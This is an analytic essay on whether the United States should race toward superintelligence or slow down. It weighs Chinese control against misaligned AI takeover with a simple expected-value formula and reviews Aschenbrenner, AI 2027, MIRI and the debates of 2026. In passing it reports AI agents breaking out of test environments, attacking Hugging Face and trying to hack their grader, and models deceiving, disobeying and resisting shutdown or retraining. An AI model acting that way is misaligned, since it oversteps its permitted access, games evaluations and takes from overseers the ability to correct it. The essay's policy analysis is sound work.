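# Race or slow down: weighing Chinese-controlled superintelligence against misaligned AI

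## The shared forecast, the two dangers and how to weigh them

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built it, but many of the people closest to the work expect it within years. People who share that forecast give the United States opposite advice. The race camp wants the country to build superintelligence first, at full speed, because it most fears one controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. The slowdown camp wants to slow or stop development because it most fears an AI that nobody controls.

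Many people in each camp accept that the danger the other camp emphasizes is real. They disagree about how large it is and how much changing the pace of American AI development would affect it. We can roughly estimate both, and the estimates combine in a fairly simple way.

### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, and accused both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Readers had some reason to take him seriously, because that summer both companies had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models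 had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In OpenAI's case, a group of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to pass the test.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it pursue the goals that people intend it to have. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the exchange. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported Hubinger's figure as a maximum of 10%, but he had given 10% as a minimum.

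On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, without halting training or giving up the American lead. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. By the next day, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slowing down, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

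Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that same Sunday that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium and that the companies could halt their work at any time. On NBC that day, he said that he wanted some guardrails, but that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Two days later he said there could be no moratorium because the United States would then lose its edge, Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). In the same remarks he backed independent auditors and more transparency from developers, and rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI.

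Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's AI talks with China, was already saying in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart just before Amodei's essay appeared, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He responded to the labs on CNBC on 21 September. Pringle quotes him as saying that they could slow down whenever they wanted to, but that the government would not take over their liability for what they built. The administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down, citing the race with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

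Johnson's refusal of a moratorium fits Senator Bernie Sanders's position better than Amodei's. Sanders had just promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, whereas Amodei says outright in his essay that pacing does not mean halting.

The invitation to the labs is harder to make sense of. If a slowdown would lose the United States its edge, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or four chief executives agreed on it among themselves. Johnson and Bessent could consistently hold both views if they expect the labs to decline, or if they prefer a slowdown that the labs can end as soon as a Chinese rival catches up. They did not say which in those interviews. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, thinks the labs will decline because each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published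 in the state-run Global Times, quotes Ma and presents both American positions as ways to contain China.

Neither side compared the two dangers on a common scale. Hubinger gave a probability for one of them, while Bessent only ranked them.

### An older split over the same dates

The disagreement predates Coxon by at least two years. It is clearest in two documents by former OpenAI researchers, because the researchers expected similar technology at about the same time.

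Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Aschenbrenner called it strikingly plausible that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Such systems would then speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs month by month. In it AI systems overtake the best human programmers early in 2027, take over AI research during that year and reach superintelligence around its end. (The title was a little more precise than the authors. Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028.)

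Their advice differed far more than their dates. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win, with the government running the effort, because he thought superintelligence would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. *AI 2027* has two endings. In the first, an American lab has strong evidence that its best system is misaligned but continues because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the second, the lab stops using that system and rebuilds from an older, more transparent one, and humans keep control. *AI 2027* does not present the second ending as a recommendation or endorse everything that happens in it. But fear of China drives the lab's fatal choice in the first ending, and it is also Aschenbrenner's main reason for hurrying.

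So people who expect the same short timeline can still favor different policies. The two documents differ largely in how they treat the months in which AI takes over AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that aligning systems smarter than their makers was a hard problem, but one that a country with a comfortable lead could solve. *AI 2027* considered it quite possible that a lab in a hurry would fail to align its systems and not find out in time.

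Readers can now begin to check both forecasts. In November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, which was about two years later than his date at publication. The news of 2026 points to an earlier date. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and both forecasts depended on it. Amodei's argument doesn't depend on a particular year for superintelligence, but he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Coxon reported that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that is a fair account of what his colleagues believe, insiders still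 expect superintelligence at about the time Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024. Nobody can say yet whether 2027 was too early.

### The two dangers and the lead

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend gain lasting control, whether or not humanity dies out. The Hugging Face attack shows on a small scale how this could happen. OpenAI wanted agents that would do well on a test. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that were irrelevant to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was slight because the agents' abilities were limited. Amodei fears a swarm that is about as misaligned but much more capable.

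A Chinese-controlled superintelligence is one that obeys the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and gives it lasting power over other countries. This requires somebody in China to have solved alignment, at least well enough for the system to take orders. If a Chinese lab builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the result is a misaligned takeover, no different for the rest of the world from one that began in California. This matters when weighing the two dangers, because a country that slows down lowers the risk from its own labs but may raise the risk from other countries' labs.

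Chinese-controlled superintelligence is one case of a wider danger, authoritarian capture, in which an unaccountable ruler or small group in any country gains lasting power through AI that it controls. An American president or a company's chief executive could also gain such power.

Whether slowing down helps China depends on the lead, which is how many months the best American AI projects are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Test results are a poor measure of this. Qi, for instance, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index for a performance gap of just 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. That figure doesn't show how long a Chinese lab would need to close the gap, and on a test that both models have nearly mastered, it may hide a large difference in ability. When AI is speeding up AI research, a six-month lead can also mean a much bigger gap in capability than it did a few years ago.

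Some people in the debate want to slow American development by no more than its lead over China, so that China does not move ahead. This is much more modest than an indefinite moratorium. Anyone comparing "racing" with "slowing" has to specify which kind of slowing they mean, since a six-month delay and a ten-year delay carry very different risks.

### Putting both dangers on one scale

Suppose someone eventually builds superintelligence, and the outcome is a misaligned takeover, Chinese control, or American control. If misaligned takeover has a value of 0 and American control has a value of 1, most of the moral disagreement is about what value to give Chinese control.

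The relative loss, or L, is the value lost if China rather than the United States controls superintelligence, as a fraction of the value lost in a misaligned takeover. L is 0 for someone who thinks Chinese and American control would be equally good, and 1 for someone who thinks Chinese control would be as bad as a takeover. On the scale, L is the distance from American control down to Chinese control, so Chinese control is worth 1 − L.

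Most people don't know their L, but they can find it with a standard hypothetical choice between certain Chinese control of superintelligence and a gamble. The gamble gives the United States control if it succeeds and leads to a takeover by misaligned AI if it fails. A person's L is the highest chance of failure they would accept. Someone who would take the gamble at a 10% risk of takeover but refuse it at anything higher has an L of 0.1.

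The value of a policy is the chance of each outcome times its value, added up. Takeover contributes nothing, American control contributes its full probability, and Chinese control contributes its probability times 1 − L. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, this simplifies to:

Value of a policy = 1 − (chance of takeover) − L × (chance of Chinese control)

Now write that line once for racing and once for slowing, and subtract. Two differences remain. The added misalignment risk is the probability of misaligned takeover if the United States races, minus the probability if it slows. The added risk of Chinese control runs the other way: it is the probability of Chinese-controlled superintelligence if the United States slows, minus the probability if it races. Racing is the better policy when

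added misalignment risk < L × added risk of Chinese control

and the two policies tie when L equals the first difference divided by the second. That value is the break-even point. Anyone whose relative loss lies above it should race, and anyone whose relative loss lies below it should slow.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Chance if the US races | Chance if the US slows | Value |
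|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 20% | 15% | 0 |
| Chinese control | 10% | 40% | 1 − L |
| American control | 70% | 45% | 1 |

Compared with slowing down, racing raises the risk of AI takeover by 5 percentage points and lowers the risk of Chinese control by 30. The two options are equally good when L is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. For someone who thinks Chinese control is a tenth as bad as a takeover (L = 0.1), racing is worth 1 − 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.79 and slowing is worth 1 − 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.81, so slowing is slightly better. Someone who accepts the same probabilities but thinks Chinese control is half as bad as a takeover (L = 0.5) should race, because racing is then worth 0.75 and slowing 0.65.

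Now suppose the moral views stay the same, but the time that slowing buys is much more useful than the table assumes, so that slowing cuts takeover risk to 5% instead of 15%. Racing then adds 15 points of misalignment risk, and the break-even point rises to 0.15 / 0.30, or 50%. The second person, who had a clear reason to race under the table's assumption, is now indifferent, and the first has a much stronger reason to slow.

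L stops mattering in the formula in two extreme cases. In the first, slowing adds no risk of Chinese control, so any cut in takeover risk is enough to justify it for everybody. This is the appeal of slowing within the lead, provided the lead is as long as its advocates think and the United States can tell when it has used it up. In the second, slowing doesn't lower takeover risk, perhaps because less careful labs move to the front of the field. Racing then adds no misalignment risk, or even reduces it, so it is the better choice for anyone who even slightly prefers American control to Chinese control.

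### Why a high P(doom) does not settle it

People in this debate often state their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions vary. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within a decade. Smith cites a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues that asked about extinction or similarly bad consequences. The median answer was 5–10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was between 15% and 20%. These figures all estimate the level of risk, but comparing racing with slowing down requires estimating the difference in risk between the two options.

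If both takeover risks in the table were 20 points higher, at 40% if the United States races and 35% if it slows, with the points taken from American control each time, the outlook would be much worse under either policy. But racing would still add 5 points of misalignment risk, slowing would still add 30 points of risk of Chinese control, and the break-even point would still be about 17%, so nobody who favored racing would have a reason to change sides. Someone who believes that AI will quite probably kill everyone can still want to race if slowing would barely improve the odds, and someone with a P(doom) of 6% can want to slow if slowing would bring it down to 1% and had few downsides.

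That calculation assumes that the chances of Chinese control stay the same as takeover risk rises. They might not, because an AI takeover would prevent Chinese control as well as American control, so a higher takeover risk should probably reduce both. If it reduces them in proportion, the chance of Chinese control in the example falls to 7.5% under racing and about 31% under slowing, and the break-even point rises slightly, from 17% to about 22%. The shift is large only when takeover is very likely. With takeover risks of 90% and 85%, the same method puts the break-even point near 86%, because neither China nor the United States is likely to end up in control. A very high P(doom) therefore favors slowing somewhat, even if the gap between the two takeover risks stays the same. At the levels in the survey, this effect is minor compared with the question of what slowing would achieve.

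In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. If that is right, the useful number is how much a given choice changes the risk. The September essay makes a claim of this kind, that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. "Greatly" could mean the 5 points in the first example or the 15 in the second, and the right choice for the person whose L is 0.4 depends on which it is.

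Bessent's remark has the opposite gap. His claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies a very high relative loss, perhaps close to 1. If L is exactly 1, takeover and Chinese control are equally bad, so the best policy is whichever makes American control most likely. In the table that is racing, by 70% to 45%. But even then, slowing is better if it cuts the risk of takeover by more percentage points than it raises the risk of Chinese control. Someone who fears Chinese control this much therefore still has to estimate how much safer a slower program would be.

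### Losses above 1, and what the simple version leaves out

L can be greater than 1. Someone who sets it that high thinks Chinese-controlled superintelligence would be worse than a misaligned takeover, and therefore worse than extinction if a takeover means that everyone dies. This view is not absurd on its face, because a regime that could never fall might inflict suffering on a vast scale for as long as it liked, and some people would prefer no future to that one. But it is a very strong claim, much stronger than the claim that Chinese rule would be terrible.

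The break-even point can exceed 100%. If racing carried a 50% risk of takeover and slowing only 5%, with the chance of Chinese control still 10% under racing and 40% under slowing, the break-even point would be 0.45 / 0.30, or 150%. Only someone who thought Chinese control more than 1.5 times as bad as a takeover would then have reason to race.

The value 1 for American control is a convention, but whether it is appropriate depends on how well the United States would behave. Distrust of one's own government lowers the stakes of the race, even if one's view of China stays the same. Suppose a person places Chinese control halfway between a takeover and a free, accountable American future, for an L of 0.5, then decides that authoritarian capture at home is likely enough to make American control worth only 0.8 on that scale. The loss from Chinese control is now 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, so L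 drops to about 0.38.

Delay also does harm, which the formula leaves out. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown could mean many more such deaths. The formula can include this harm by subtracting it from the value of slowing. If the harm is 0.01 on the scale, the break-even point in the first example falls from 17% to 13%. People who care mostly about those alive today will put the harm higher than people who care mostly about the long future, for whom a delay of a few years matters very little compared with a permanent loss.

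The largest simplification is the assumption that someone eventually builds superintelligence. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to halt and kept to it, neither danger would arrive while the halt lasted, and the comparison would need another branch with its own probability and value. As of November 2026 they had agreed on much less. The dialogue Bessent described that month includes exchanges on how to test models and communication about serious incidents, but no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September the Chinese Foreign Ministry had also pushed back against the American companies' calls to slow down, as Curi and Caputo noted.

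## The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is still the fullest argument for racing by someone who takes misalignment seriously. He had spent the previous year on alignment research at OpenAI, and the prospect of the final period before superintelligence terrified him. He still wanted the United States to build superintelligence first, partly because he thought that was the safest course.

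### Power, permanence and time to spend

The argument starts with military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence, or perhaps only months if AI research sped up enough, could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors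 for each remaining missile.

A dictator with that power might never lose it. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a revolt, but robots programmed to obey one leader would do neither. Aschenbrenner says he trusts free societies because they can find and correct their mistakes. A permanent dictatorship could put an end to that. His objection doesn't depend on American values being the right ones, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are. In a footnote to *Superalignment*, his chapter on alignment, he suggests that superintelligence might let authoritarians dominate for billions of years. These arguments point to a high relative loss, although he concedes that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone.

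The case for racing depends on China having a chance of winning. Aschenbrenner thought it had a good one, because it could build power plants faster than the United States and steal what it couldn't invent. He believed American labs had such poor security that Chinese spies could take the key algorithms or the finished model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project relying on today's supply chains might install hardware containing Chinese "trojan horses" in its own data centers, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. Racing without fixing these weaknesses would do little to keep China from getting superintelligence, and might just give it more advanced technology to steal.

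Aschenbrenner was optimistic that alignment could be solved technically but feared that AI would advance too quickly. When he wrote, the main method was to have people rate an AI's behavior and train it toward what they rated highly. This stops working once the raters can't judge what they see, for instance a million lines of code in a programming language the AI invented. He proposed extending human supervision with AI assistants that flag suspicious lines, tools that look inside a model for signs of lying, and models that reason in readable English. If that was enough to make slightly superhuman systems trustworthy, millions of copies of them could work out how to align their successors. He called this "muddling through" and gave the first stage "a pretty reasonable shot". He was more afraid of the next stage, when AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a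 year and the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

This is why Aschenbrenner cared so much about the lead. A country two months ahead would have no time to stop and check its systems, while one two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of the transition, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He called this "cashing in" part of the lead. He therefore defended racing early so that the country could slow down at the most dangerous moment.

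Aschenbrenner didn't expect a treaty to provide that time. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheated could dominate the other, and he thought neither side would hold back for long.

### How much added risk a racer can accept

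This argument doesn't require a low P(doom). Aschenbrenner thought misaligned superintelligence was probably not the biggest danger from AI, but he also wrote that failure could easily be catastrophic and might, at the extreme, look like a robot rebellion. He can still favor racing as long as it adds little misalignment risk compared with slowing down.

The extra takeover risk someone can accept from racing depends on L and on how much slowing would add to the risk of Chinese control. If slowing would add 30 percentage points, someone with an L of 0.1 can accept up to 3 extra points of takeover risk, and someone with an L of 0.9 can accept up to 27.

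Aschenbrenner apparently thought that racing would reduce the risk of misalignment. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter, he writes that American leadership is realistically the only path to safe AI as well as to freedom. If he is right, racing is better for both, and there is no trade-off. But this depends on the United States using its lead to improve safety when the time comes, which he doubted. He complained that no lab had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. In *The Project*, he proposed that the government take charge, because competing companies would find it hard to hold back together.

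In September 2026 nearly the opposite happened. The biggest labs endorsed slowing down, and the administration refused, citing China. A defender of Aschenbrenner could answer that it is too early to use the lead to slow down, or that the lead is too short to allow it. But AI systems are already helping to build their successors, which is when he wanted to use the extra time. If a government will not slow down then, a longer lead improves safety much less than he hoped.

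His technical optimism is also somewhat less convincing now. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, concludes that research on deceptive behavior by AI weakens it, and that looser export controls and commercial deals are not the security response he expected. In 2024 he took comfort from AI systems often doing what people meant, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face this summer did not. This evidence makes it harder to assume that a fast program would solve alignment, though it doesn't show that slowing down would.

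### Racers who expect little trouble from AI itself

Many of the people who argued for racing in September 2026 put much less weight on misalignment than Aschenbrenner did. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September President Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He was open to guardrails but said that "negative forces", which he did not identify, were predicting things that would not happen. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says that Trump and his allies tend to dismiss safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

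Three days after Trump's remarks, Elliot Leavy (2026) made a more developed case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models (ones anyone may download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both routes. Amodei wants outside inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that strangers have already copied. Leavy thinks that China is already winning the open-weight contest, since users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months, and that this gives it leverage over developing countries. He treats Amodei's safeguards mainly as handicaps in the competition.

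A very low P(doom) does make the case for racing easier. If the risk of AI takeover under racing is only 2%, slowing down can reduce it by at most 2 points. If slowing down also adds 30 points of risk of Chinese control, the break-even point is at most 7%, so almost anyone who prefers American to Chinese control should race. But this argument depends on the 2% estimate being right. Trump offered reporters no evidence for his view of the risk, and even if Sacks's suspicion about Coxon's motives is correct, the warning could still be true.

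Racers also disagree about what winning requires. Leavy wants American open-weight models to spread as widely as possible. Aschenbrenner thought that openly releasing the most advanced systems would give the Party free access to American superintelligence, which it could run on more hardware and with less caution.

### Three fears about a Chinese lead

"We can't fall behind China" can express at least three different fears, and they affect the comparison in different ways.

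One fear is that the Party would rule badly. Aschenbrenner writes that "the torch of liberty will not survive" Xi Jinping getting there first. This fear raises L but doesn't change the probabilities or the break-even point, so a person can hold it strongly and still want to slow down if racing adds enough takeover risk.

Another is that Chinese developers would be less careful about alignment. That would raise the risk of takeover if the United States slows, and so lower the added misalignment risk from racing. In the first example, the chance of Chinese control was 10% under racing and 40% under slowing. If a quarter of those Chinese superintelligences escaped control instead, the total risk of takeover would be 22.5% under racing and 25% under slowing. Even someone who saw no difference between American and Chinese rule would then have reason to prefer racing. The added misalignment risk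 would be zero if one in six escaped.

The same carelessness makes Chinese control less likely, because an escaped superintelligence doesn't obey the Party. In the example, the added risk of Chinese control falls from 30 points to 22.5. Supporters of racing can fear both outcomes, but they can't assume that the same Chinese system is both fully controlled by the Party and out of anyone's control.

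Aschenbrenner offers little evidence that Chinese developers would be less careful. He says they could get through the transition faster *if* they were willing to be less cautious, and he allows that the Party might stifle AI with regulation because it felt threatened. His stronger argument is that if China steals an American model, the American lab's safety precautions no longer protect anyone, and the world depends on China's precautions instead.

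The remaining fear is that a Chinese lead in AI would be a military danger even if nobody built superintelligence. Johnson called losing the race a threat to every American, and Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Our formula leaves this harm out, but we can subtract it from the value of slowing, as with the harm from delayed cures. If the harm averaged 0.03 on the scale where takeover is 0 and American control is 1, the break-even point in the first example would fall from 17% to 7%. A slowdown that kept the United States ahead would not cause this harm.

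Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls the military danger "more asserted than demonstrated" in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He asks how having a slightly better model would lead to domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it's unclear why the United States could still control it.

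I find the first half of that only partly convincing as an answer to racers, who are usually worried about a lead that grows.

A small advantage in model quality matters more if the best model builds the next one. But racing can also create military danger. Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for each side to strike first, before the other gained a permanent lead, and that risk counts against racing.

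### Winning, and then what?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks racers what the winner does next. Suppose the United States reaches human-level AI a year before China. Xi Jinping declares a national emergency and orders a crash program, whose researchers now know that human-level AI is possible. During its year of supremacy, the United States could hack the Chinese program, bomb it, share the technology, or simply enjoy fast economic growth. Branwen doubts that any American government would choose the violent options, and sees little point in winning if the government only enjoys the growth until China catches up.

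Branwen calls the reply "ask the AI for a better idea" unserious, because the AI's workable plans may be the ones its owners have already refused to carry out. After 1945 the United States could in theory have kept its nuclear monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union, as the mathematician John von Neumann urged, but it was never going to do so.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that the United States would offer China a deal once an American victory was certain. The United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and agreed not to build a rival superintelligence. He argues that China would accept because it would know it had lost the race. He models the deal on Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology, and on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

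The deal works only if China believes that the United States would stop it from catching up, which is the threat Branwen doubts. That threat is more credible if the American lead keeps growing. China might then be further behind than before even after reaching last year's American level, and the United States might be able to disable its program without a war. Branwen's objection is much harder to answer if the lead is large but not decisive.

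Racers can also reply that the United States doesn't need a plan for using its victory if the main aim is to deny victory to China, whose leaders might be readier to use force. This is reasonable, but a year's head start may only postpone Chinese control. In the first example, racing lowers the risk of Chinese control by 30 points. If half of that reduction were only a delay, slowing down would add 15 points of risk instead of 30, and the break-even point would double to 33%.

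### When the rival reacts

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing into four claims about a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for an advantage big enough to allow complete world domination.

- The theoretical thesis: some possible AI technology would give a superpower such an advantage.
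- The beneficial hegemony thesis: it would be good for the United States to get that advantage first, all else being equal.
- The practical thesis: the United States can build the technology under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- The race optimality thesis: trying to build it is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail, even if rivals react.

Aschenbrenner's chapters on power and dictatorship mostly support the first two. A person can accept both, and even the practical thesis, but still reject the last one, because China may respond with a crash program, sabotage or a preemptive attack. Both countries might then cut corners on safety and end up worse off than if neither had raced.

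Mateusz also doubts the practical thesis. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Cyberattacks may not be an easy substitute for war. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, took years to prepare, and China would defend its AI program better than Iran defended its centrifuges. An AI might be able to overpower or wreck civilization and still not be a reliable tool for defeating China. In that case, a race would carry the full risk of takeover without securing China's defeat.

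How much superior technology helps in a war depends on the aim. It destroyed an army in 100 hours in the Gulf War, but it couldn't build a stable government in the later war in Iraq. Racers who only want to prevent Chinese domination need something closer to the Gulf War victory. But stopping a nuclear-armed China from ever building its own superintelligence would require much more control over the country than the coalition sought over Iraq in 1991.

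Racers usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did. In early 2025, Mateusz found little evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was seeking world domination through AI, and warned that an American crash program could create the rival it was supposed to beat. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's response to the labs in September 2026 gives the racers some support, since it did not welcome a slowdown, but objecting to a proposal from American companies is very different from launching a crash program.

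The reaction strongly affects the result. If it raised the risk of takeover under racing from 20% to 25% in the first example, racing would add 10 percentage points of misalignment risk instead of 5, and the break-even point would rise from 17% to 33%. If half of racing's protection against Chinese control were also temporary, the break-even point would be 67%. Racing would then make sense only to someone who thought Chinese control was at least two thirds as bad as a misaligned takeover.

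## The case for stopping

There are two different arguments for stopping the development of superintelligence. The first is that current methods would almost certainly lead to a misaligned AI takeover, so it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first. The second is that even a moderate risk of takeover is enough reason to stop when added to the other dangers of racing, such as war. Either argument could support the same treaty, but the second depends on a much higher chance that China would cooperate.

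### Near-certain doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but changed his mind within a few years. MIRI now says the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

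According to MIRI's *The Problem*, developers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior. Natural selection, for instance, favored humans who reproduced, but it gave them drives such as a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped being a good guide to healthy eating once people invented junk food. An AI that persistently pursues any goal has reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off or retrained. Engineers normally fix faults by trial and error, but a superintelligence that can't yet take over has good reason to behave well, so its behavior reveals little about what it would do if it could. MIRI concludes that developers would have to get alignment right on the first attempt that mattered.

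MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. It doesn't think a well-funded crash program would solve alignment, because too few people can tell a sound solution from a fatal one. It can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers. On this view, Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead of a year or two for safety work is unlikely to succeed.

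A review of the book in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, objects that the conclusion depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who gave each pessimistic answer an 80% chance and treated the three as independent would put the risk at about 50%. That is a terrible risk, but who builds superintelligence, and how carefully, could still matter a great deal.

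### "China will build it anyway"

If AI takeover is nearly certain, winning the race is almost worthless, but stopping alone doesn't reduce the risk if China continues. Suppose any superintelligence has a 95% chance of escaping its makers, and China will build one if the United States doesn't. Racing might then lead to takeover 95% of the time, American control 4% and Chinese control 1%. If the United States stops alone, it may delay superintelligence, but the chance of takeover is still 95%, and China gets the other 5%. Racing therefore adds no misalignment risk, and the break-even point is zero. By our formula, anyone who prefers American to Chinese control should race, though for someone with an L of 1 the gain is only 0.04 on the scale.

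MIRI accepts this. It says that oversight in the United States and a few close allies "will not suffice", and it wants an effective worldwide ban. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most other people who want to pause AI also want the pause to be mutual, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI as saying that China would have to sign the treaty.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any government, including China's, would sign a ban on superintelligence if it understood the danger. They concede that a reckless state might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great power. But they think the real odds are so bad that building superintelligence is suicide, which governments rarely choose. North Korea, for example, broke international law to get nuclear weapons but hasn't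 used them. If some leader remained unconvinced, they argue, the countries that did understand the danger could threaten to use force, and should accept even war if the other side escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this position into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and stopped dangerous research, while people kept using today's safe applications. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members could punish outsiders with sanctions and asset restrictions and, if nothing else worked, carry out targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI's governance team argues that the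 treaty wouldn't need every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter superintelligence development in countries that stayed out.

Those measures might work against a small holdout, but China has its own chip industry and, unlike Iran in 2025, nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing its data centers could start a catastrophic war. The answer to "China will build it anyway" therefore depends mostly on China choosing to join.

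MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements that suggest China might agree to halt AI development. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for keeping AI under human control. In September the country's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity wrote that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement. It listed deception and disobedience among the risks, and covered reports of models resisting shutdown. These warnings are specific and come from people with authority, but the officials ask for rules, monitoring and emergency plans, and none of them offers to halt development.

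The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), it warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down either. The same post suggests that Chinese companies have started to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to train itself entirely. This looks much closer to the gamble that Yudkowsky and Soares describe than to a fear of suicide. One of Smith's two criticisms of the safety movement in September was that it still had to make China "properly scared". The movement hasn't scared the American government enough either, since President Trump called the warnings exaggerated. Scher and colleagues admit in their July 2026 version that the political will for their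 treaty does not yet exist.

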